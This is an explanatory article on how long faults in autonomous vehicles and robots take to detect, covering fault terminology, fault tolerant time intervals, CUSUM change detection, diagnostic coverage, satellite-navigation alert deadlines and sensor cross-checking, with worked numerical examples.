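# How long failures in autonomous vehicles and robots go undetected, and how they are monitored

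## What counts as a failure, and when has it been detected?

Autonomous vehicles and robots sense their surroundings, choose what to do and do it without a person checking each decision. They include driverless taxis and trucks, delivery robots, drones and some of the robot arms in warehouses and factories. Drivers do most of the detecting when ordinary cars fail, but driverless cars rely on their own software, the company that runs them, or outsiders such as passengers, police officers and regulators. Detection can take from a fraction of a second to many months, depending on who or what does it and on what counts as a failure.

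### Fault, failure and harm

Suppose a robot that delivers groceries along pavements is programmed to stop when its distance sensor reads 50 centimetres to the nearest person or object. Its owner requires it never to come closer than 30 centimetres. Damp gets into the sensor, and it starts to overestimate distances, by one more centimetre each day.

The damp sensor is a fault, meaning a defect or abnormal condition in hardware, software or a learned model that can lead to wrong behaviour. For twenty days the robot stops slightly closer to things than its designers intended, but still within the rule. On day 21 it stops 29 centimetres from a pedestrian's leg, which is a failure because the robot's behaviour departs from what it should do, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Harm in this case would be a bruised shin, which may never happen.

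This vocabulary comes from work on computer reliability, above all *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. They add a step between fault and failure called an error, which is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. In the robot, the error is the wrong number in memory. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant, and many errors never affect the system's outward behaviour. They also define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to decide, usually afterwards, where the trouble began. Any statement of how long a fault lasted therefore rests on an estimate of when it started, as with the robot, where nobody saw the damp get in.

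Many machines fail with nothing broken. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, point out that a neural network with no errors in its code or hardware can still give a wrong answer on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike its training data. In an example from Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a vision model learns from street images whose labels include no category for dogs, and then a dog crosses the road. The model cannot identify the dog correctly because it has no category for dogs, even though every component would pass inspection.

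Avižienis and colleagues write that a system can fail by breaking its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second case is common with learned models, since developers train them on examples instead of writing out rules, and it is often hard to find anything that could be called a specification.

A broken part often leaves a trace that a self-test can find, such as a missing signal or an odd voltage, but a working part that does the wrong thing leaves none. Ferreira and colleagues note that a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a trace, because a model can be wrong with high confidence. Unfamiliar input is also an imperfect sign of failure, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and models make mistakes on familiar ones. Symptoms can also overlap, since a defective camera and fog both degrade the image. Antonante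 and colleagues therefore separate detecting a fault from identifying the component responsible. A vehicle may only need to detect the fault to stop safely, but whoever repairs it needs to know which component is responsible.

*J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering standards body SAE International, defines failure more narrowly. It uses "system failure" only for malfunctions that keep the automation from performing as its designers intended. A car that works as designed but misreads a road layout its designers never considered would seem to fall outside that term. The broader definition counts the misreading as a failure, as other road users would.

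### Operating without human validation

A machine operates without human validation when no person approves each perception or action before it takes effect. Someone in a control room may still advise the machine when it sends a request, and engineers may review its logs a week later, after it has acted.

For road vehicles, this kind of operation is usually called Level 4. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, such as one part of a city. If it cannot continue safely, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, usually a controlled stop, without anyone on board or elsewhere having to take over.

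The current edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), sums this up as human driving "not needed to mitigate risk", but warns readers not to mistake these short descriptions for the definitions. It also says that the levels describe the role each party has by design, not how well anyone performs it. Classifying a system as Level 4 therefore establishes which party is responsible for noticing a fault, but is not evidence that the fault will be noticed.

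Remote assistance helps mainly with problems the vehicle has already detected. It is advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle, which still drives itself. SAE International calls it "event-driven", meaning that it begins when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. In one example from SAE's standard, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on. If a vehicle misreads the road and nothing on board registers a problem, nothing prompts it to request help.

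Remote agents can also give wrong advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one such case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In Austin in January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped and sent a remote agent a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme, has since published guidance on training remote assistants, which covers qualification, remedial training and the measurement of performance (AVSC, 2026).

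### What went with the driver

Drivers notice faults, such as a new vibration, a noisy bearing or a strange turn by the car, and report them. Two examples in the 2021 edition of SAE International's driving automation taxonomy show how detection passes from the driver to the automated driving system (ADS). In both, a bad brake caliper pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. In a car with partial automation, the driver sees it leaving its lane and corrects it or switches the feature off. In a Level 4 car, the ADS has to recognise the pull, correct for it and keep driving in a limited way until it can stop.

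At Level 3, a person must stand ready to take over, and the standard relies on that person to notice a burst tyre or a broken suspension part even when the ADS has raised no alert. At Level 4, the person in the same seat is a passenger with no such duty. Any sign of failure that a driver would have felt now has to be detected by a sensor and interpreted by software, and someone must have anticipated it. A passenger may well feel a vibration, but probably doesn't know how that particular car normally rides.

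In trucking, the driver has a formal role in detecting failures. *Short-term Maintenance Planning of Autonomous Trucks for Minimizing Economic Risk* describes the driver of a manual truck as "a sensor, inspector, and decision-maker". Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Driver vehicle inspection report(s)*, as the rule stood in June 2026, truck drivers must report defects in writing at the end of each day's work. The report covers at least eleven items, including service brakes, steering, tyres and emergency equipment. Before the truck goes out again, the company must repair any listed defect likely to affect safety.

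So a fault that the driver notices should reach the company the same day. But a driver who finds nothing does not have to file a report, so a missing report can mean either that the truck is sound or that the driver inspected it carelessly.

Removing the driver also changes how a vehicle is maintained. *Short-term Maintenance Planning of Autonomous Trucks for Minimizing Economic Risk* (2021) expects driverless trucks to run close to 24 hours a day, which leaves less time for planned maintenance and makes unplanned repairs more likely. Several parties may be responsible for maintaining a shared vehicle, and *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that many of them will not have ready access to inspect it.

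An operator can make up for much of the fault detection lost when there is no driver. It can inspect every vehicle before dispatch and record measurements continuously, which no driver did. People also miss faults. SAE International does not expect even a person ready to take over driving to notice the glass falling out of a side mirror on the highway. I expect machines to be better than people at detecting faults that engineers foresaw and set up monitoring for, and worse at detecting the rest.

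### Eight moments, and the clocks between them

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault or failure until a specified observer recognises it. The observer may be the machine, its operator or a regulator, so "detected" is ambiguous unless the report says which. For example, a company could correctly report that its vehicles detect sensor faults within a second, even if a regulator took half a year to recognise the same defect.

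The delivery robot is one of a fleet of 400. It carries a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system while it operates and can raise an alarm or trigger a safe response. This monitor compares the distance sensor's reading with a rough estimate from the camera and raises an alarm when the two differ by 35 centimetres for half a second.

| Moment | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | Day 0 | Damp enters the sensor. |
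| The machine detects it | Day 35, half a second after 10:00 | The robot nears a parked bicycle on its first trip of the day. Sensor and camera differ by 35 cm, and the monitor raises an alarm. |
| The machine reaches a safe state | Two seconds later | The robot pulls in to the wall and stops. |
| The operator recognises the event | Day 36 | A technician tests the sensor on a bench and finds that it reads long. |
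| The operator recognises a pattern | Day 78 | An analyst notices that technicians have replaced the same sensor on eleven robots, all from one production batch. |
| A regulator or the public learns of it | Day 92 | The company tells the city that licenses the robots. |
| A fix is deployed | Day 110 | The company has replaced the whole batch, and every robot now checks its sensor against a marked wall each morning. |
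| The fix is shown to work | Day 200 | The wall check has caught four drifting sensors from other batches, none more than 5 cm out. |

The monitor detected the fault half a second after the disagreement reached its limit, which was 14 days after the first failure and 35 days after the fault began. The city took 92 days. All four figures are correct, and a press release could report any of them as the detection time.

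The seconds matter for the safety of a single trip. The robot's half second of detection and two seconds of stopping must together fit within the fault tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A delay of days or weeks affects everyone who meets the other 399 robots.

People can see an event without recognising it. At 10:04 on day 35, a remote worker saw a stationary robot on her screen and sent a van to collect it. Until the bench test, nobody at the company, including her, knew that it had been crowding pedestrians for two weeks.

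Recognising a pattern takes even longer, because one bad sensor is weak evidence of a fault in the whole batch. Avižienis and colleagues use a separate term, dependability failure, for when individual failures over a period have become too frequent or too severe. The delay also has to be measured from the first robot affected. If another robot from the batch began to drift three weeks before this one, the operator took 99 days to find the fleet-wide defect, not 78.

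These moments can come in a different order. Suppose that on day 25 a pedestrian found the robot 25 centimetres from her ankle and wrote to the city, where a clerk filed her letter under pavement clutter. She would have known of a failure ten days before the robot's own monitor raised an alarm, and the city would have had her letter on file for 67 days without recognising that it described a failure.

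This fault took three weeks of drift to produce its first failure, so two weeks without a failure after day 110 would have proved very little. The evidence on day 200 is better because faults did occur and the new check caught them.

### Coverage and false alarms

Monitoring coverage is the share of failures that are recorded and recognised as failures through at least one monitoring channel. At forty stops a day, the robot stopped too close 560 times from day 21 through day 34. On the morning of day 35, coverage of those failures was zero, because the monitor's limit was too wide to catch them and nobody had recognised the one recorded in the clerk's file as a failure. If the technician then replays the camera logs and identifies all 560, coverage becomes complete, but every detection is still late. A channel can also detect some failures quickly and miss many others. A low count of recorded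 failures may mean that the machines rarely fail or that coverage is poor.

A tighter limit would catch the drift sooner but cause more false alarms, which are warnings when nothing is wrong. At 20 centimetres, the monitor would have caught the drift on day 20, before any failure. But glare makes the camera in this type of robot overestimate distances by up to 25 centimetres, so on bright days robots with no fault would pull in to the wall and stop all over the city. After enough of these false alarms, the remote staff would probably start to restart stopped robots without checking them, including the one with the damp sensor.

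## How fast must a fault be caught, and what does speed cost in false alarms?

The delivery robot's monitor had an easy deadline because a machine moving at walking pace can stop almost at once. A car at city speed covers 15 metres in a second, so its designers have to work backwards from the moment of a crash to find how long the monitor can take. A shorter deadline leaves the monitor with less evidence, so it raises more false alarms. For simple cases, engineers can calculate both the deadline and the false alarm rate that results from meeting it.

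### The time budget

Car makers do this under ISO 26262, the international standard on hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its terms are defined in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), a vocabulary volume that ISO has since marked for revision. The central term is the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI), which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event.

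A safety mechanism uses that time in two stages. The fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection, and the fault reaction time interval runs from detection to a safe state. Together they make up the fault handling time interval. *Automating Fault Detection Time Interval in Automotive Functional Safety Using HIL Simulation* (Lengare, Yadav and Shiraskar, 2025) describes how engineers test this interval by injecting faults and timing the response. If handling takes longer than the FTTI, the company is not allowed to count the mechanism as effective, as Köhler and Bertsche explain in *Cyclisation of Safety Diagnoses*. In their example, a driver can tolerate losing power steering for 100 milliseconds, so detection and reaction together must take no longer than that.

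Waiting can take up much of the detection interval. According to a safety manual from Texas Instruments (2023), some checks on a safety chip run continuously while software starts others periodically, and the figure that matters is the longest time a check can take to find a fault. Controllers also "debounce" a symptom, meaning they wait for it to persist before treating it as real. The robot's half second of disagreement was a debounce. Suppose a check runs every 50 milliseconds and must fail three times in a row. A fault that begins just after one check can then take 150 milliseconds to confirm, which is too long for the steering.

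A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a fault makes its software lose a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. If the brakes can slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 18.75 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 225 / 12). The car covers the remaining 21.25 metres in about 1.4 seconds, and in that time it must detect the fault, decide to brake and build up brake pressure. At 20 metres per second, the same brakes need about 33 metres to stop the car, which leaves only a third of a second.

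Designers of real systems work with time limits this short or shorter. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2021) analyses a BMW system with two channels, each able to drive the car. When one channel fails, the system has 200 milliseconds to switch to a working fallback, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after failing to detect it in nine consecutive camera frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those fourteen frames would last 1.4 seconds.

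Computing takes up some of the time. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which a timer starts part of the perception work every 100 milliseconds and the processing chain that locates the vehicle has a deadline of 20 milliseconds. Because processing time varies with the scene and the processors' other work, they conclude that nobody can rule out an occasional missed deadline. They want software to detect a likely miss while the computation is still running, early enough to trigger an emergency stop.

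### When does the hazardous event begin?

In the braking example, the FTTI depends on what counts as the hazardous event. It is 40 / 15, or about 2.7 seconds, if the event is the collision, but 1.4 seconds if the event is the last moment at which braking could still prevent the collision. A monitor that caught the fault and applied the brakes after two seconds would appear to meet the longer deadline, but the car would still hit the obstacle at about 10 metres per second.

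Engineers often rely on judgement to decide how fast a fault must be caught. They can record definitively when the fault occurs, but current practice leaves the onset of the hazardous event to subjective opinion, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. The standard calls on companies to identify the fault tolerant time interval and divide it up, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) found very little guidance in the standard on how to do so.

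As a remedy, Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021) propose in *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that the companies building a truck first agree on how far a malfunction may move it before the risk becomes unreasonable. Experiments and simple equations of motion then turn that distance into a time, the FTTI. For example, if a parked truck starts to accelerate by itself at 1 metre per second squared, the FTTI is one second if the companies accept half a metre of movement and two seconds if they accept 2 metres.

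The 2024 proposal instead scores the danger to a vehicle from 0 to 100 at each moment, using factors such as proximity, relative speed and visibility. The companies involved choose the score at which a hazardous event begins. Engineers inject a fault, measure how long the score takes to reach that threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard as its FTTI. But a more dangerous situation that nobody tested could produce a shorter time.

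*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a missed object by how hard the car must brake to avoid hitting it. In the example above, a car that starts to brake after one second must decelerate at 4.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. If it starts after two seconds, it must decelerate at 11.25 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. The paper measures a false alarm by how much speed the car loses when it brakes for an object that isn't there.

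Someone still has to judge what distance, score or braking force is acceptable. These methods express that judgement as a number that another company or a regulator can dispute, which I think is most of what we can expect of them.

### Adding up weak evidence

Some faults, such as a sensor no longer sending data, are obvious from a single reading. Others shift the readings by less than their normal scatter, so a monitor has to collect several before it can distinguish a fault from random variation. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The goal is to detect a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate.

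The simplest method, which Walter Shewhart devised for factory quality control, raises an alarm when a single reading crosses a limit. It ignores all earlier readings, so it can be very slow to find small changes. E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the steps:

1. Start the total at zero.
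2. For each new reading, work out how probable it would be with the fault and how probable without it. Divide the first probability by the second and take the natural logarithm. The result is positive if the reading fits the fault better and negative if it fits normal operation better.
3. Add the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

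In symbols, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)]), where W is the total, x the reading, and f₀ and f₁ the probability densities of readings without and with the fault. Without the reset to zero, months of normal readings would build up a large negative total, which readings from a new fault would have to cancel before they could trigger an alarm.

Suppose a car compares two distance sensors, and the gap between them normally scatters around zero in a bell curve. A knock to one sensor then moves the average gap by one standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter. In this case the logarithm in step 2 works out as the reading, in standard deviations, minus 0.5. With an alarm threshold of 3, far too low for real use, a run might look like this:

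| Reading | Gap (standard deviations) | Added to total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 (first after the knock) | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 3.8 (alarm) |

A healthy pair of sensors would produce a gap of 2.1 or more about once in 56 readings, so no single reading here is unusual enough to signal a fault. The alarm goes off because five readings together fit the fault much better than they fit normal operation.

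### The price of a faster alarm

After a fault, the total rises on average by a fixed amount per reading, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is how much information, in nats, each reading gives on average about whether the fault is present. If the readings follow a bell curve and the fault shifts their average by μ standard deviations, the divergence is μ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per reading.

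The threshold controls false alarms. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the guarantee that with a threshold of b, the average number of readings before a false alarm is at least e to the power b. To average at least a million readings between false alarms, a designer can therefore set the threshold at ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. A total that climbs by 0.5 per reading takes about 28 readings to get there. In general,

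delay in readings ≈ ln(average readings between false alarms) / information per reading.

At ten readings a second, 28 readings take 2.8 seconds, twice the time available to the car in the braking example. The false alarm rate isn't very good either. One false alarm per million readings is one about every 28 hours, so a thousand cars driving around the clock with one such monitor each would produce some 860 false alarms a day.

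| Shift (standard deviations) | Information per reading (nats) | Average time between false alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 28 hours | 11 seconds |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 hours | 2.8 seconds |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 28 hours | 0.7 seconds |

To halve the delay at the same signal strength, the designer has to lower the threshold to about 7, which cuts the guaranteed average time between false alarms from 28 hours to two minutes. The formula is pessimistic, because e to the power b is only a lower bound on that time. A fuller calculation for this bell-curve case gives a delay of about 2.4 seconds for the slower setting and a false alarm roughly every ten minutes for the faster one. No taxi company could run a car that braked for no reason every ten minutes, and each false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. In the BMW system, preventing false shutdowns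 of automated driving and switching to the fallback in time are both safety goals in the standard's strictest class.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making them ten times rarer adds less than half a second here. Signal strength has a larger effect. Halving the shift quarters the information in each reading, which quadruples the delay to 11 seconds. Doubling the shift cuts the delay to 0.7 seconds, which is within the car's time budget and leaves time to react. A designer who needs a faster alarm will usually gain more from a less noisy sensor, or from a second independent measurement of the same fault, than from adjusting the threshold.

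A better algorithm wouldn't avoid this. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that as false alarms become rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest that any method can achieve. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first result of its kind, and Lai and Moustakides later strengthened it. By comparison, a Shewhart limit with one false alarm per million readings would take about 19 minutes, on average, to catch the one-standard-deviation shift.

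This optimality applies to average delay, but a car approaching an obstacle has a hard deadline. If the average delay is 1.4 seconds, a large minority of detections take longer, and all of those are too late. Halme and Koivunen discuss alternatives that penalise long delays more than proportionally, for cases where the harm from an undetected change grows quickly.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that designers know how readings are distributed both before and after the fault, that each reading is independent of the last, and that the change is abrupt. None of these assumptions holds fully for real machines.

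Designers can usually collect plenty of normal readings, but "normal" changes with rain, glare and traffic. They know much less about what readings would look like after a fault that has never happened. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that tries every candidate fault and keeps the one that fits the readings best. This version generally can't just update a running total, so it needs more computation, and engineers often limit it to a recent window of readings.

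Independence is a poor assumption for cameras, because ten frames from the same second share the same fog and low sun. If each new frame mostly repeats the previous one's errors, it adds little information, so doubling the frame rate won't halve the detection delay. Repeated errors also make runs of bad readings, and therefore false alarms, much more common than the formula predicts. Xie and colleagues show that the theory extends to dependent data if the monitor evaluates each reading conditional on earlier ones, which requires a model of how the readings depend on each other.

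The damp sensor on the delivery robot drifted gradually, with no single moment of change, and its early readings carried almost no information about the fault. A test for a sudden 20-centimetre jump would be poorly suited to the first weeks of that drift. Other faults last only a moment and end before the total reaches its threshold.

The 2.8 seconds is therefore best read as what a monitor could achieve with clean data and known distributions. Monitors for perception and learned controllers work with messier data, and their designers generally have to set thresholds from recorded examples.

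### Faults in a backup

A fault in a backup may leave no evidence, because nothing uses the backup until the main system fails. ISO 26262 calls a fault latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it within a set time. A driverless car has to rely on the safety mechanisms alone. In the BMW system, control units run diagnostics at start-up before automated driving can begin. Schmid and colleagues warn that an undetected failure in normal operation, or a second failure while the car is running on its fallback, leads directly to loss of the system.

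Some components are hard to test more than once per trip. Köhler and Bertsche describe a car's 12-volt battery, which must be able to power the steering in an emergency. Measuring the battery's internal resistance (the change in voltage divided by the change in current) is a good way to judge its health and requires a large pulse of current. Starting the engine supplies a pulse of hundreds of amperes, but there may be no comparable pulse until the next start. Switching on the seat heaters at intervals to create one would waste power and annoy the passengers. A battery that fails ten minutes into a trip could therefore go unnoticed for the rest of it, although the steering can tolerate a loss of power for only 100 milliseconds.

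Engineers measure the quality of such tests by their diagnostic coverage, the rate of dangerous failures a test detects divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Diagnostic coverage is a prediction about a design, while monitoring coverage counts failures that people or machines recorded. The prediction can be no more accurate than the list of failure types it is based on.

Take a backup brake controller with one dangerous failure per million hours, and continuous checks with a diagnostic coverage of 90%. The other 10%, one failure per ten million hours, stays hidden until a periodic test. Such a failure is about equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average share of time in which the backup is secretly broken is then approximately

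undetected failure rate × test interval / 2.

If the car runs the test at every start and an average trip lasts one hour, the share is 10⁻⁷ × 1 / 2, or 5 in 100 million. For a driverless taxi with the same hardware and test that runs for 150 hours between restarts, the share is 150 times larger, at 7.5 in a million. Vehicles built to run almost without a break will need another time to run the tests that ordinary cars run at start-up.

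The formula assumes that the periodic test finds every hidden failure. Suppose it misses a tenth of them, and the taxi's working life is 20,000 hours. The missed failures occur at a rate of only 10⁻⁸ per hour, but they stay hidden for the rest of the vehicle's life, so on average they leave the backup broken for about 1 part in 10,000 of that life. That is over ten times the contribution of the failures the test finds. Past a certain point, improving the test therefore helps more than running it more often.

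The average also applies only to backups. Köhler and Bertsche object to using it for faults that can cause a hazardous event by themselves. For those faults, a test at the next start comes too late, and the probability of harm keeps growing over the vehicle's life. Even for backups, multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and a flooded compartment or the failure of a shared power supply can disable both systems at once.

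### A detection deadline for satellite navigation

Car makers derive a fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) for each hazard themselves. In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets detection deadlines for satellite navigation in Annex 10 of its international standards. Each deadline, called a time-to-alert, is the maximum time allowed for a warning to reach the user after a position signal becomes too inaccurate to trust.

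For Category I precision approaches, a common class of instrument landing approach, the limit on time to alert is 6 seconds. EGNOS, the European system that broadcasts corrections and warnings for satellite navigation, allots 5.2 seconds to detecting the problem and delivering the alert and 0.8 seconds to the user's display, according to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels 420 metres in 6 seconds. Early feedback from users suggests some interest in shorter limits of 1.5 to 5 seconds.

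The deadline comes with a limit on how often the system may miss it. *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a Philippine regulation that reproduces ICAO's text, sets such a limit for GPS without such a correction service. The probability that a distance error exceeds 4.42 times the accuracy bound a satellite broadcasts, with no alert within 10 seconds, must not exceed 1 in 100,000 per hour. For EGNOS, the European Space Agency (ESA) lists a time-to-alert of under 6 seconds with an integrity risk of 1 in 10 million per hour for non-precision approaches, which have no vertical guidance.

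The rules also restrict false alarms, though less directly. The Philippine text limits unscheduled interruptions of the GPS signal, and an operator that withdrew a satellite at every doubtful reading would breach that limit. A designer therefore has to meet limits on the delay, the probability of exceeding it, and interruptions at the same time. This is the same trade-off between fast detection and false alarms as in CUSUM.

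Two conditions make this easier for satellites than for cars. First, the signal requirements assume a fault-free receiver, according to the Philippine aviation authority's version of the rules (CAAP, 2023), so they don't cover a broken unit in the cockpit. Second, EGNOS has ground stations at precisely surveyed positions, so it can check satellite data against known values. A car has no surveyed position for a pedestrian, so its perception monitors must rely on other evidence of errors.

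## How do autonomous vehicles check their own sensors and perception?

A driverless car has no verified record of the street ahead to compare its perception with, so its monitors have to rely on indirect checks. They check whether the computers are running on time, whether each sensor's readings are physically possible, whether the sensors agree, and whether the car's behaviour follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. When a check fails, a simpler controller can take over and stop the car.

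### Checks on a single component

The most basic check uses a heartbeat, a short message that each program sends at fixed intervals. A separate timer, called a watchdog, raises an alarm if the messages stop. Suppose the camera software sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds and the watchdog reacts when two in a row are missing. If the software crashes just after sending a heartbeat, the alarm comes 200 milliseconds later.

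A program can keep sending heartbeats while it works on old data, so engineers add deadline checks. Each image has a timestamp, and the program that receives it rejects it if it is too old. If an image is half a second old, a car travelling at 15 metres per second has moved 7.5 metres since the camera took it.

Plausibility checks examine the readings themselves. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) gives the example of a motion sensor whose readings must fall within a range known in advance. A monitor can also compare a sensor's latest reading with its recent ones. A car at 15 metres per second that receives ten GPS positions a second moves 1.5 metres between them, so a position 20 metres from the last one must be wrong. The delivery robot's sensor would have passed this test every time because it drifted slowly.

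These checks find real problems. On the morning of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi sent a recalibration request for its right front camera, according to the investigation that Cruise (2024) published. Technicians cleaned the sensors, ran calibration tests and closed the job before noon. That evening the car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street, but investigators found no failed part.

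### Checks between sensors

Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in the lane, and the monitor accepts differences of up to 3 metres. If the camera gives 40 metres and the radar 55, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

A third sensor can help identify which one is wrong. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives 41 metres. If only one sensor is wrong, it must be the radar, because if the camera were wrong, the radar and lidar would both be right, yet their readings differ by 14 metres.

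| Camera | Lidar | Radar | True distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | none | 55 m | 40 m | The monitor detects a fault but cannot locate it |
| 40 m | 41 m | 55 m | 40 m | The vote correctly rejects the radar |
| 55 m | 55 m | 40 m | 40 m | The vote wrongly rejects the radar |
| 55 m | 55 m | 55 m | 40 m | The monitor detects nothing |

In the third case, the obstacle is an unlit black car at night. The camera receives too little light from it, and its paint reflects too little of the lidar's laser, so both measure the distance to a wall 15 metres behind it. The vote then discards the radar's reading, which is the only correct one. In the last case, the radar's software also filters out the car because it is stationary, so the sensors no longer disagree.

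Sensors can be wrong together more often because of a shared cause than by chance. If a vehicle has three sensors, each wrong in one encounter per thousand, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together in about 3 encounters per million (three pairs × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If one in a hundred of the camera's errors has a cause that also defeats the lidar, that adds 10 per million, more than three times the number due to chance. Adding another sensor with the same weakness would do little to reduce these shared errors.

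Antonante, Spivak and Carlone turn this reasoning into a general method, which they adapt from work on faulty computer processors. They draw each module, meaning a sensor or a program, as a point, and draw an arrow from one module to another that it tests. Each test returns pass or fail. A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than κ modules are faulty. For n modules, this requires three things:

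1. κ is at most (n − 1)/2, so sound modules are in the majority.
2. At least κ other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to κ − 1, any group of n − 2κ + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The third condition rules out layouts in which two different sets of faulty modules could produce the same results. Under the first condition, a system of two modules cannot locate any faults, a system of three can locate at most one, and a system of five can locate at most two.

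Three sensors can identify at most one faulty sensor among themselves, and three tests are enough to do it. Suppose the camera tests the lidar, the lidar tests the radar, and the radar tests the camera. If only the radar is faulty, the lidar passes its test and the radar fails. The radar's test of the camera could go either way, since the method assumes nothing about tests by faulty modules. A faulty camera alone cannot explain these results, because the working lidar would have passed the radar. A faulty lidar alone cannot explain them either, because the working camera would have failed the lidar. Five modules in a similar ring could still locate only one fault, because only one module would test each. A designer can work out this limit from the diagram of tests before the car drives.

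The graph can also cover a stretch of time. Each run of a module becomes a separate point, and extra tests check, for example, whether an object has moved further than it could have between two frames. Extra tests never reduce the number of faults that the system can locate, but they don't remove the problem of shared errors. Three sensors over three frames make nine points, so the system can locate at most four faults. One sensor that is wrong in all three frames counts as three faults, but a camera and a lidar that both miss the black car in all three frames count as six, which is too many to locate.

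Antonante and colleagues tested their monitor in a simulator with Apollo Auto, an open-source driving system. One scenario recreated a 2020 crash in Taiwan where a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect an overturned truck. Apollo crashed too, and the monitor detected the failure. The monitor added less than 5 milliseconds of computing time on one processor core. The theory behind it relies on a working module's tests always being correct, which is harder to guarantee on a street, where a camera and a lidar have different ranges and fields of view.

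### Rules about behaviour over time

Some errors only become visible over several seconds. Engineers can describe what should happen in signal temporal logic, a notation that puts time limits on the words "always" and "eventually". For example, the rule that the gap to the car ahead must stay at 10 metres or more for the next five seconds is

always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 10 m).

The monitor can calculate the margin by which the car keeps or breaks the rule, called the robustness. For an "always" rule, this is the smallest margin in the period, and for an "eventually" rule it is the largest. For example, if the gap must always be at least 10 metres and it measures 14, 12, 11, 9, 12 and 13 metres at one-second intervals, the margins are 4, 2, 1, −1, 2 and 3 metres, and the robustness is −1 metre. The shrinking margin gives some warning before the car breaks the rule.

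How quickly a monitor can detect a failure depends partly on the form of the rule it checks. If a condition must always hold, the monitor can report a violation at the first bad reading. If the car must stop within two seconds, the monitor usually has to wait the full two seconds before it can report a failure, which uses up part of the fault tolerant time interval.

Similar rules can apply to perception. For example, a rule might state that a pedestrian within 10 metres of the car cannot disappear from the software's list of objects unless a sensor has measured them moving away. But if the software never detects the pedestrian, the rule never applies, and the monitor counts it as satisfied. Antonante and colleagues point to earlier work that checks object detectors with a related notation, Timed Quality Temporal Logic.

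### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can prove little about a learned driving system, but they can often analyse a controller that only slows and stops the car. In a simplex architecture, the learned system drives as long as this simpler controller could still bring the car to safety. A monitor switches to the simpler controller just before it would be too late.

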